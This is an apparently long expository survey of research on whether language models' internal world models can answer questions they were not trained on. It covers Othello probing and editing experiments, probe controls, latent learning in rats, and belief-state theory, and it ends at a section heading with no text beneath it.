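# Whether language models' internal world models answer questions they were never trained on

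## World models, probes and what counts as a new question

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, usually the next word or part of a word in a text. Researchers have found that these networks often hold information about the things their data describe, even though nobody trained them to supply it. For example, researchers can work out from the numbers inside a network where the discs lie on a game board, where a city is on the map, or which box in a story contains the keys. A world model is an internal representation that corresponds in this way to the state of whatever produced the data.

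A network can have a world model without being able to use it for every question the model could answer. It might use its representation of a board position only to pick legal moves, and be unable to use it to judge whether white is ahead. Or it might be able to use the representation to answer any question about the board. "Is white ahead?" is a novel query in this example because the answer depends on the modelled world and the network was never trained to give it. Whether a network can answer such queries matters to anyone who wants to check what an AI system holds to be true, because a network can contain information that it cannot use in its answers.

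### A model that reads Othello moves

Training by next-token prediction begins by splitting the data into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, game moves or turns in a route. The network receives the start of a sequence and computes a score for every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would score higher another time. For example, "dog" should end up with a high score after "The best pet is a" (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). The network might arrive at that score by tallying word combinations or by computing something about pets, and the training objective alone does not determine which.

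Researchers look for world models in a network's activations, the numbers it computes, layer by layer, while it processes an input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, made this tractable by training a small GPT-type network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network has one token for each of the 60 tiles on which a player can place a disc (the four centre tiles start out full). They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it which tiles are next to each other. In games that were not in the training data, its top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

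A list of moves doesn't directly show the current board, so a person would have to replay the game, with all its flips, to know that E6 is white. To find out whether the network computes something equivalent, researchers train a probe. They run many games through the network, record the activations after a given move, label each recording with the true state of E6, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe computes three weighted sums of the activations, one each for black, white and empty, and picks the largest. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of computation between the activations and the sums. It can detect information that is encoded in more complex ways, but it also does more of the computation itself.

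Reading the Othello board from a model's activations at first seemed to require a nonlinear probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then showed that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". So a probe may fail only because the researcher picked the wrong labels.

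A probe leaves the network unchanged. In an intervention, the researcher edits the activations partway through a run until the probe's output for E6 changes from a white disc to a black one, then lets the remaining layers finish and checks whether the predicted moves change as the rules of Othello require. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset. A researcher could fine-tune the Othello network on games labelled with the side that is ahead and measure how many examples it needs to learn to predict the label.

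### A definition that experiments can check

People use "world model" loosely enough that some heated arguments have no clear subject. That, at any rate, is the complaint from which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out. Their definition starts with a world and an observation function, which turns the world into the data that the network receives. They then cut the network in two at some layer. The front part turns input into activations, and the back part turns activations into output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function, in practice a probe, can recover from them a simplified version of the world. For Othello the pieces look like this:

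| Symbol | Piece of the definition | In the Othello case |
|---|---|---|
| W | world | the game as the players play it |
| α | observation function | writing down the moves |
| X | input | the list of moves |
| f₁ | front part of the network | the layers up to the cut |
| Z | activations | the numbers at the cut |
| f₂ | back part of the network | the layers after the cut |
| Y | output | scores for the next move |
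| M | simplified world | the colour or emptiness of each tile |
| φ | modelling function, from W to M | looking at the board |
| g | simple map, from Z to M | the probe |

Two routes from the game to the board must agree, so that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for each state w of the world. The left side passes through the written moves (α), the front of the network (f₁) and the probe (g), while the right side (φ) gives the board directly. Real networks rarely satisfy this equation exactly, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation. They read an imperfect match as a sign that the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

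Both g and φ have to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Otherwise, one could take any function of the activations, declare its values to be M, and find a world model in every network. A very complicated g would also leave it unclear whether the network or g had done the computing.

Three further conditions exclude cases that satisfy the equation trivially. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the input. Li, Hopkins and colleagues noticed an example of this problem in Othello when they designed their probes. A tile is occupied if its token has appeared in the list of moves, and a linear function can check that, so finding the occupied tiles in the activations is not evidence that the network learned a world model. The colour of a disc is a better target, because it depends on the order of the moves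 and on every flip since the disc was placed.

A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output. (Here the word does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) A network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable will have sentiment in its activations, since the task all but requires it. But the Othello network outputs scores for next moves, and a set of legal moves does not by itself determine the colour of every disc. Of the three conditions, this one is the most relevant to novel queries, because a question about the board would hardly be new if the trained output already revealed the board.

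The *causal* condition concerns the back part of the network. One half of the activations could encode a perfect board while the later layers use only the other half. To exclude this, the definition requires the world model to predict some aspect of the output that varies from case to case. If h extracts that aspect, there must be a function φ₂ with h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)). The standard example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which researchers found a single neuron that tracked the reviewer's mood. When they held the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron meets the condition because it determines the mood of the text, even though it does not determine the next character. A world model that determines the whole output is "causally complete", which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect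 to find only in synthetic tasks.

They intend the definition to be weak. It requires the network to represent the current state, but not to simulate how an action would change it. It also leaves out accuracy, because a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe board from the moves, and they see no use in saying that such a table has a model of the game. The definition has a more important gap for novel queries. All three conditions concern the network's input and the output it was trained to produce, so a representation of the board could meet all three and still be of no use to the network for counting white discs.

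### How a probe can mislead

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the researcher's task on its own if it has enough examples, enough capacity, and activations that still contain the input in some form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how serious this is. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to name each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 labels. For comparison, they created a control task in which every word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 labels and kept it wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

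The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. The nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on the real labels alone would not have distinguished the two. Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, had little effect on selectivity. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words and so to memorise their labels.

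*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the method as the baseline for probes, and researchers have adapted it to other material. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes geographical knowledge, describes a control that randomly shuffles the target values. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses random labels tied to positions in a chain of reasoning, since a probe might otherwise score well just by recognising the position. Each adaptation takes thought. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of probing, Belinkov (2021) points out that the original method suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences. Board positions raise the same difficulty because they have no obvious counterpart to a vocabulary.

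A second control runs the same probe on a network with random weights. Such networks scramble their input but preserve information about it, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of that information. At the best layer, the nonlinear Othello probe misclassified 1.7% of tiles in the trained network and 26.2% in the untrained one, so the probe was evidently not computing the board from the moves by itself.

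To test the "learned" condition, one can also train the probe on the raw input or on simple statistics of it. This control is hard to pass for text, because counts of which words occur near which others already contain rough linear maps of many relations, such as the one between countries and capitals. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore write that it would take more work to conclude that language models learned the well-known linear maps of places and dates found inside them. They also warn that, by a theorem of Floris Takens, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity is enough to reconstruct the shape of an n-dimensional system's full dynamics, so a network that appears to have discovered hidden variables may have done little more than keep its last few inputs.

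Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, try to separate more rigorously how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network and how much from the probe itself. They trained a network on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, each paired with the starting and final grids. The intermediate grids shape the data but never appear in it. They then train the probe on the true intermediate grids, and again on the grids that would result if the robot's commands had different meanings. The network was trained only on the true meanings. If the probe does better with these, and the altered meanings are not inherently harder to probe for, they can prove that part of the accuracy comes from what the network learned. This method requires knowing what the data would have looked like under other rules, which is easy for a toy programming language but close to meaningless for, say, a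 version of English in which "dog" is not a noun.

Even a perfectly controlled probe leaves open whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents it. Belinkov describes a study that supports this worry. Researchers trained models on data in which a certain linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes still recovered the property from those models. To learn whether a network uses a representation, one has to intervene on it.

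### Latent learning in rats

Almost a century ago, psychologists found that animals can have information without using it. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes rats that ignored the food and water they came across in a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, but rushed to the right places when they were put back in hungry or thirsty. The psychologist Hugh Blodgett introduced the term "latent learning" for this kind of behaviour in 1929, and Edward Tolman developed the idea in the following decades. The behaviour fitted badly with the prevailing behaviourist view that animals learn only associations between a stimulus and a response.

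*Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, summarises the best-known version, an experiment that Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. One group of hungry rats found food at the end of the maze from the first day and got steadily faster. Another group never found any and improved little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day, then overtook the first group. These rats had been learning the maze all along, though their running times showed little sign of it until day 11.

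These experiments are less conclusive than their fame suggests. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, counts it as an error to say that they show unequivocally that animals learn without reinforcement. Getting out of a maze may be a small reward in itself. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes that the kind of exploration beforehand also has a large effect on later learning. The evidence is weaker for Tolman's more ambitious claim that rats can work out shortcuts. In his 1946 "Sunburst" maze, rats that knew a roundabout route to food seemed to pick out a direct path they had never taken. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of the experiments.

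Latent learning experiments and the Sunburst maze test different abilities, so the maze's poor record does not undermine the evidence for latent learning. A rat that becomes hungry and runs to food it once ignored is using a location it already stored, while taking an untried shortcut requires it to infer a route it was never shown. Questions put to language models differ in the same way, so a model's success at recalling a fact for a new purpose is weak evidence that it can infer new facts.

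### Four meanings of "the model can answer"

In the least demanding sense, a model answers a question if an outsider can decode the answer from its activations. A researcher who already knows the true colour of square E6 in thousands of games trains a probe on those activations, and the probe then gives the colour in new games. With the right controls, this shows that the network contains the information. But the researcher supplied both the question and the method for reading the answer, and the network did only what it would have done without the probe.

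A stronger claim holds if the representation also drives the trained output, so that editing the represented state of E6 changes the predicted moves in the right way. This rules out the pond. It doesn't show that the model can answer new questions, because predicting moves is what it was trained to do. Predicting the next move may require only some facts about the board, or may require them only in combinations useful for that task.

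Another test is whether the model can learn the new question from a few examples, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. This resembles the case of the day 11 rats, which needed little further experience because of their earlier wandering. The number of examples must be compared with a baseline, for the same reason that probes need controls: with enough examples, a network that knew nothing about the board could learn the question from scratch. A good probe result does not guarantee that the model will learn from few examples. Belinkov reports a discrepancy between the representations on which probes do well and those that matter when researchers fine-tune the model on the same property.

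In the strictest sense, answering a question means replying when someone asks it directly. The Othello network cannot do this because its vocabulary consists of 60 tiles, so it cannot receive the question or output "white". A general language model can attempt it, but its training set is drawn from much of the internet and contains questions of nearly every kind, so it is hard to be sure that the question is new. Researchers in this field put much of their effort into finding questions that a model can be asked and that are clearly new, for instance by inventing a small world inside the prompt or by teaching a model invented facts in one form and asking for them in another. Lampinen and colleagues hold that AI systems mostly fail at latent learning of this sort.

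Each of the four senses does not always presuppose the one before it. For example, a model may answer correctly from a memorised phrase without using the representation that a probe has found. Showing that the model used the representation would require intervening on it while the model answers the new question. Showing that an edit changes the model's next-token predictions is not enough.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal part in the model's response there, and inert if a probe can decode it but it plays no such part. A representation is flexibly deployable if it is also deployable in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. The same board representation can therefore be deployable for choosing a move and inert for counting discs, so the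 claim that it is inert is incomplete unless the task is specified. An inert representation can also become deployable. Lepori and colleagues found that structures models had picked up from a prompt were largely inert in simple follow-up tasks, while *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few demonstrations can get models to use them.

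## Theory: what predicting the next token requires a model to represent

A network can predict the next token perfectly while treating two histories as one, provided that every continuation is equally probable after either history. Two such histories, h and h′, are called predictively equivalent, meaning that P(c | h) = P(c | h′) for every finite continuation c. If these probabilities differ for even one c, a model that merges the histories will get a next-token probability wrong somewhere along that continuation.

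John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem about this in 1957 for the simpler case in which continuations are only legal or illegal. It concerns finite automata, which are machines that have a finite number of states, read one token at a time and change state by fixed rules. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton that distinguishes legal sequences from illegal ones has exactly one state for each group of histories that have the same legal continuations.

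Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, adds the probabilities. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call the groups of predictively equivalent histories causal states and build them up in stages. They first group histories by the probabilities of the next token, then split any group whose members differ on the next two tokens, then on the next three, and so on without limit. They prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does, and that this grouping is the simplest that does so and is unique, apart from histories with zero probability. But causal states are guaranteed to be the simplest grouping only when the goal is to predict arbitrarily far ahead. If only the next L tokens matter, one can merge histories whose predictions differ only after that without predicting any worse.

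### Five positions on a line

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a world small enough to work out by hand. A walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions. Each token moves the walker left, leaves it in place or moves it right, and the moves in the data are chosen at random from those that keep it on the line.

| Position | Legal next tokens | "Left, left" | "Right, right" |
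|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | illegal | legal |
| 2 | left, stay, right | illegal | legal |
| 3 | left, stay, right | legal | legal |
| 4 | left, stay, right | legal | illegal |
| 5 | left, stay | legal | illegal |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same next-token distribution, with probability one third for each of the three tokens. The next-token partition therefore has three groups: position 1, position 5 and everything in between. Networks that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on new questions tended to treat states in the same group alike. Two-step continuations split the middle group, since "left, left" is illegal from 2, "right, right" is illegal from 4, and both are legal from 3. Longer lines need longer continuations to tell all the middle positions apart, and a line of 101 positions needs 50 steps.

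Training scores a model on one token at a time, but the next-token partition isn't enough, because the model has to predict again after each token. If it has merged positions 2, 3 and 4 and the walker then goes left, it can't tell whether the walker is now at the end of the line. For any two tokens a and b, P(ab | h) = P(a | h) P(b | ha), so correct next-token probabilities after every history fix the probabilities of all longer continuations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove the counterpart for finite automata: a model can generate exactly the legal sequences if and only if it gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right after every legal history.

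A model whose next-token predictions are almost always valid may still be far from having a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with room is a legal move. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh makes legal moves in more than 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board. They therefore compare longer continuations in their own tests.

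### The end of an Othello game

The Othello network trained on random games. After 59 moves of such a game, discs cover 63 of the 64 tiles, and the only thing left to predict is whether a player can take the last one. Black might hold 50 of the discs on one board and 13 on another, but the two histories are predictively equivalent if the same last tile is playable on both. No token follows the final move, so all finished games are predictively equivalent.

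To predict moves, the network needs to represent the colours of the discs during the game, because they determine which moves are legal, but it never needs to count the discs to work out who won.

What a model must represent depends on its training data. Othello players who were trying to win might take more risks when behind, and a network that predicts their moves might then have to track the score. If each transcript ended with a token naming the winner, the network would also be trained to predict who won. Ordinary text is full of such tokens, so training rewards a general language model for tracking far more than the Othello network does.

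### Three classes of question

Questions about a modelled world fall into three classes, depending on what settles the answer:

| What settles the answer | On the line | In Othello | What a perfect predictor must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next-token partition | Is the walker at an end of the line? | Is E6 a legal move? | The answer, at every step, because the output gives it away |
| The full predictive state, but not the next-token partition | Is the walker at 2 or at 3? | Would E6 be legal after D3? | Enough to tell the histories apart when the difference matters |
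| Facts about the history or the world on which no prediction depends | How often has the walker stayed put? | Who won the finished game? | Nothing |

How much a model has to work out in advance depends on its architecture. A recurrent network passes only its internal state from one token to the next, so that state must contain anything it will need later. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at earlier tokens. It could work out again at each step whether the walker is at an end of the line, without ever computing whether the walker is at 2 or at 3. The theory's requirement is therefore firm for recurrent networks but only a hypothesis to test for transformers.

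A model may be unable to report even information that a perfect predictor must hold. The line model has three output tokens, and training adjusts only how its activations turn into scores for those three. To answer "position 3", it would need a second mapping from the same activations to a different set of answers, and the training objective doesn't reward having one. This applies even to questions that the next-token partition settles. For example, an observer can count the legal moves from the Othello network's scores, but the network doesn't output the count itself.

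Conversely, a model may contain facts that its task doesn't need, as in the study that Belinkov describes. A probe might find the winner of a finished game, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

### Belief states in trained transformers

On the line and in Othello, the history fixes the state of the world. Often it doesn't, and the best a predictor can do is keep track of probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether small transformers do so. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can hold a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule turns belief η into

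η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is a row of probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Each belief about three hidden states is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 tokens and fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the linear map alone did not produce the fractal.

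Mess3's next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so it can't show whether a model represents more than it needs to predict the next token. A second process can test this. It repeatedly emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) far better than distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). So the transformer distinguished histories that have the same next-token probabilities. However, the beliefs appeared only when all layers were taken together, not in the final layer or any other single layer, and using all layers also gave the linear map more parameters to fit. Their absence from the final layer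 agrees with the theory, since only the next-token probabilities have to reach the output.

The theory doesn't require models to represent beliefs linearly, either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the three-bit task perfectly without doing so. Trained networks do represent beliefs linearly, but that is an empirical finding about what training produces.

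Later work examines how transformers arrive at these beliefs. Bayes' rule is applied to tokens one at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier tokens, processes them in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with less weight on distant ones. This produces a different fractal, which the rest of the layer transforms into approximately the right one. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when a process consists of independent parts, transformers represent the parts in separate subspaces, even if they have room for one joint representation. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange information and finds that their individual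 beliefs are components of the whole system's belief state.

In the most demanding test, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six open general-purpose language models prompts of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the beliefs could be recovered more accurately from the activations than from the true next-token probabilities. When the researchers replaced one belief with another in the activations, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief.

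But changing a belief usually changes the next-token probabilities too, so those shifts don't show that the models use the parts of the belief that don't affect the next token. Balcells and colleagues therefore also edited beliefs in directions that don't change the next-token probabilities. These edits carried through to later layers, but it is unresolved whether they affect predictions further ahead. The models' outputs also didn't use all the information in the activations. In most cases, a readout trained on intermediate layers predicted the next token better than the model did, although the readout had the advantage of training on the true probabilities.

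Shai and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why board positions appear in networks trained on games, since each board determines the distribution of future moves. That distribution doesn't always determine the board, however, because different boards can have the same future, as happens at the end of an Othello game. Shai and colleagues also note that beliefs about a realistic board game would need more dimensions than the network has, so it would have to compress them. What it would discard is an open question, and the answer matters a good deal for questions the network wasn't trained on.

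### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals. The paper uses "world model" in a stricter sense, to mean an approximation of the transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in one state leads to another state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions and rules that don't change. The agent sees the state in full and acts deterministically. Its goals consist of up to n subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between such sequences, and on each goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent can then compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

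|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability one half and an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle 101 subgoals, and at most 0.01 if it can handle 10,001. So even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which half it pursues. Similarly, a gambler who knows a coin's bias might have to bet on either "at most k heads in n tosses" or "more than k". The value of k at which the gambler switches bets reveals the bias, more precisely for larger n.

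With n = 1 the bound is useless, and Richens and colleagues show that no proof could give a useful one. They construct an optimal policy for short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their first action. This policy is compatible with any value of the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover the probabilities from it. A next-token predictor is also scored one step ahead in training, but it reveals more than the short-sighted agent because it outputs a probability for every token rather than just a chosen action.

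In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment.

Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. As with a probe, an outsider extracts the model. The researchers expect such a model to help agents with tasks outside their training, but the theorem doesn't establish that an agent can use it this way.

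The theorem also assumes competence at many goals. An agent trained to maximise a single reward only has to distinguish situations that call for different actions, and may discard everything else. If Othello had a button that won the game, the best player would press it on the first move and never need to represent the board. Chess endgame tables play perfectly by looking up each position, and contain nothing that resembles a concept of chess. It is less clear how much agents discard in practice, because training usually stops well short of the optimum, and an agent that started out as a language model may keep representations that its reward no longer requires. A smaller network trained only to copy that agent's choices would be under less pressure to acquire those representations.

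## Reading and editing board positions in models trained on game moves

A network that rarely picks an illegal Othello move might have memorised its training games, so Li and colleagues tested for this first. They trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, which left out a quarter of all possible games. On test sequences it had never seen, this network's top move was illegal only 0.02% of the time, compared with 93% for a network with random weights. A network trained on about 110,000 championship games picked illegal moves 5.2% of the time.

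The Othello network has eight layers, each producing 512 activations for every move in the list. Nonlinear probes that classified tiles as black, white or empty got 11.3% of them wrong after the first layer and did best after the seventh. Linear probes got at least 20% wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% error rate for a network with random weights.

### Mine, yours and empty

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* showed that the linear probes did so badly because their labels were black and white. The network predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both with the colours exchanged, so it makes sense for the network to store whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Suppose that one direction in the activations stands for "the disc on D3 is mine". This direction indicates a black disc on black's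 turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe for "black" would need to give it a positive weight on black's turns and a negative weight on white's, but a linear probe uses the same weight on every turn. A nonlinear probe can avoid this problem by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is.

A linear probe using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 90.9% of tiles correctly after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. A linear probe for black and white reached about 75% on the same network, and always guessing a tile's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. This suggests, independently of the probes, that the network sorts discs into "mine" and "yours".

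Other researchers have found the same encoding. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, reached 99.5% probe accuracy with a network they trained themselves. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the probes and used them to make near-perfect edits to the network's board positions.

### One edit, step by step

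A position from the very start of a game is small enough to follow by hand. Black begins with discs on D4 and E5, and white with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens with E3, which traps the disc on E4 and turns it black. White now has a single disc, on D5, and three legal moves. Suppose a researcher wants the network to compute as though the disc on E4 were still white:

| Board | White discs | Black discs | Legal moves for white |
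|---|---|---|---|
| Actual, after E3 | D5 | D4, E3, E4, E5 | D3, F3, F5 |
| Edited | D5, E4 | D4, E3, E5 | C4, D3, E2, E6, F5 |

The researcher gives the network the move list, which contains only E3, and stops the computation after a layer. For each tile, the probe has three lists of 512 weights, one each for mine, yours and empty. White is to move, so a white disc counts as "mine". The researcher takes the weights for "E4 is mine", multiplies them by a constant and adds them to the activations:

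x′ = x + αp

where x is the list of 512 activations, p is the list of weights and α sets the strength of the edit. The next layer then runs on x′ instead of x.

Editing a single layer this way is often not enough to change the model's predictions. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the original disc, since later layers can still draw on activations that the edit left unchanged. When they repeated the edit at the following layers, the change persisted. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed.

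If the network uses its representation of the board to pick moves, F3 should now lose its high score, because playing there would no longer trap anything. The scores for C4, E2 and E6 should rise. The move list can't cause these changes, since it is the same as before. The edited board also can't have appeared in training. Black's first move always turns one of white's two discs, so no game reaches a position with three black discs and two white ones.

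To score an edit, the researchers take the network's top N tiles, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and count the illegal tiles included and the legal ones left out. If F3, an illegal move, stayed in the top five and E2, a legal one, was left out, that would be two errors. Li and colleagues tried 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. Their method was more laborious than adding a vector, because they adjusted the activations in many small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board.

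| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, nonlinear probe, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, nonlinear probe, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, linear probe | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, linear probe | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each illegal tile in the top N displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means one misplaced tile in about 17 positions. The network made no more errors on unreachable boards than on reachable ones, which is hard to explain if it only stores which moves tend to follow others.

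### What the edits establish

Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, compares the experiment to a story about a crow that sits outside a window and hears two people call out their Othello moves. The crow begins to call out legal moves too. One of the players finds seeds on the windowsill laid out like the current board and moves some of them, and the crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It is fair to conclude that the crow uses the seeds to choose its moves. Li adds that the crow may still not know what makes a move good or what it means to win.

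The edits similarly support the conclusion that the network's representation of the board plays a causal part in its predictions, even on boards that its training could not have contained. But every test measured only which next moves the edited network predicted. The edits also can't test every disc equally well. If a disc's colour doesn't affect which moves are legal, a successful edit and a failed one lead to the same predictions.

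The training games affect how much of the board influences a network's output. Li and colleagues edited the discs in a position one at a time and recorded how much each edit changed the probability of the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, almost no discs mattered except those that made the move legal. Many other discs also mattered in the network trained on championship games, as one would expect if it had learned from players with strategic reasons for their moves.

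*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, includes this dependence on the output in its description of the Othello network. It treats the network's internal model as the activations together with the pathways through which they influence next-move predictions. On that description, the experiments have found a representation and one pathway out of it. Later researchers fine-tuned the network to test how easily it could acquire another pathway.

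A probe can sometimes read the board from a network that doesn't use it to predict moves, the task it was trained on. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, picked legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from one-layer networks about as accurately as from the first layer of bigger ones. But editing the board in a one-layer network did not change the predicted moves as the rules require, so the network was not using it. A four-layer network did use its board.

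In Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were close to their most accurate there. The network's structure plausibly explains this for the final layer. The scores for each move are little more than a weighted sum of that layer's activations, and a weighted sum of single tiles can't check whether one player's discs enclose the other's. The network must therefore have already worked out the legal moves by then, and the board representation is left over from earlier computation. However, the study averaged over only 50 games and edited one layer at a time, so some of the failures may come from the editing method.

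### Seven more language models

The Othello network is a small model built for one purpose. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, each both from scratch and from a version pretrained on text. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top predicted move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on text seldom helped much, and it often made the results worse when the models were trained on few games.

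When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose from less than 0.1% for a single move to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Two separate single-move errors would add up to less than 0.2%. Yuan and Søgaard take the rise to mean that one-move tests overstate how well the models have mastered the game, but they don't establish the cause.

They also compared the models with one another instead of using probes, which can pick up spurious correlations. They learned a linear map from one model's final activations to another's and measured how well the mapped activations matched the second model's. Similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provide.

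It seems weaker to me than an edit would be, because the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games.

On random games, models with that little training picked illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time. Bart and Mistral, the best-matched pair, each did so about a third of the time. Two models can evidently have very similar activations even if neither has learned the rules correctly, perhaps because both track simpler things such as the move number or which tiles are occupied.

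### A board built from local rules

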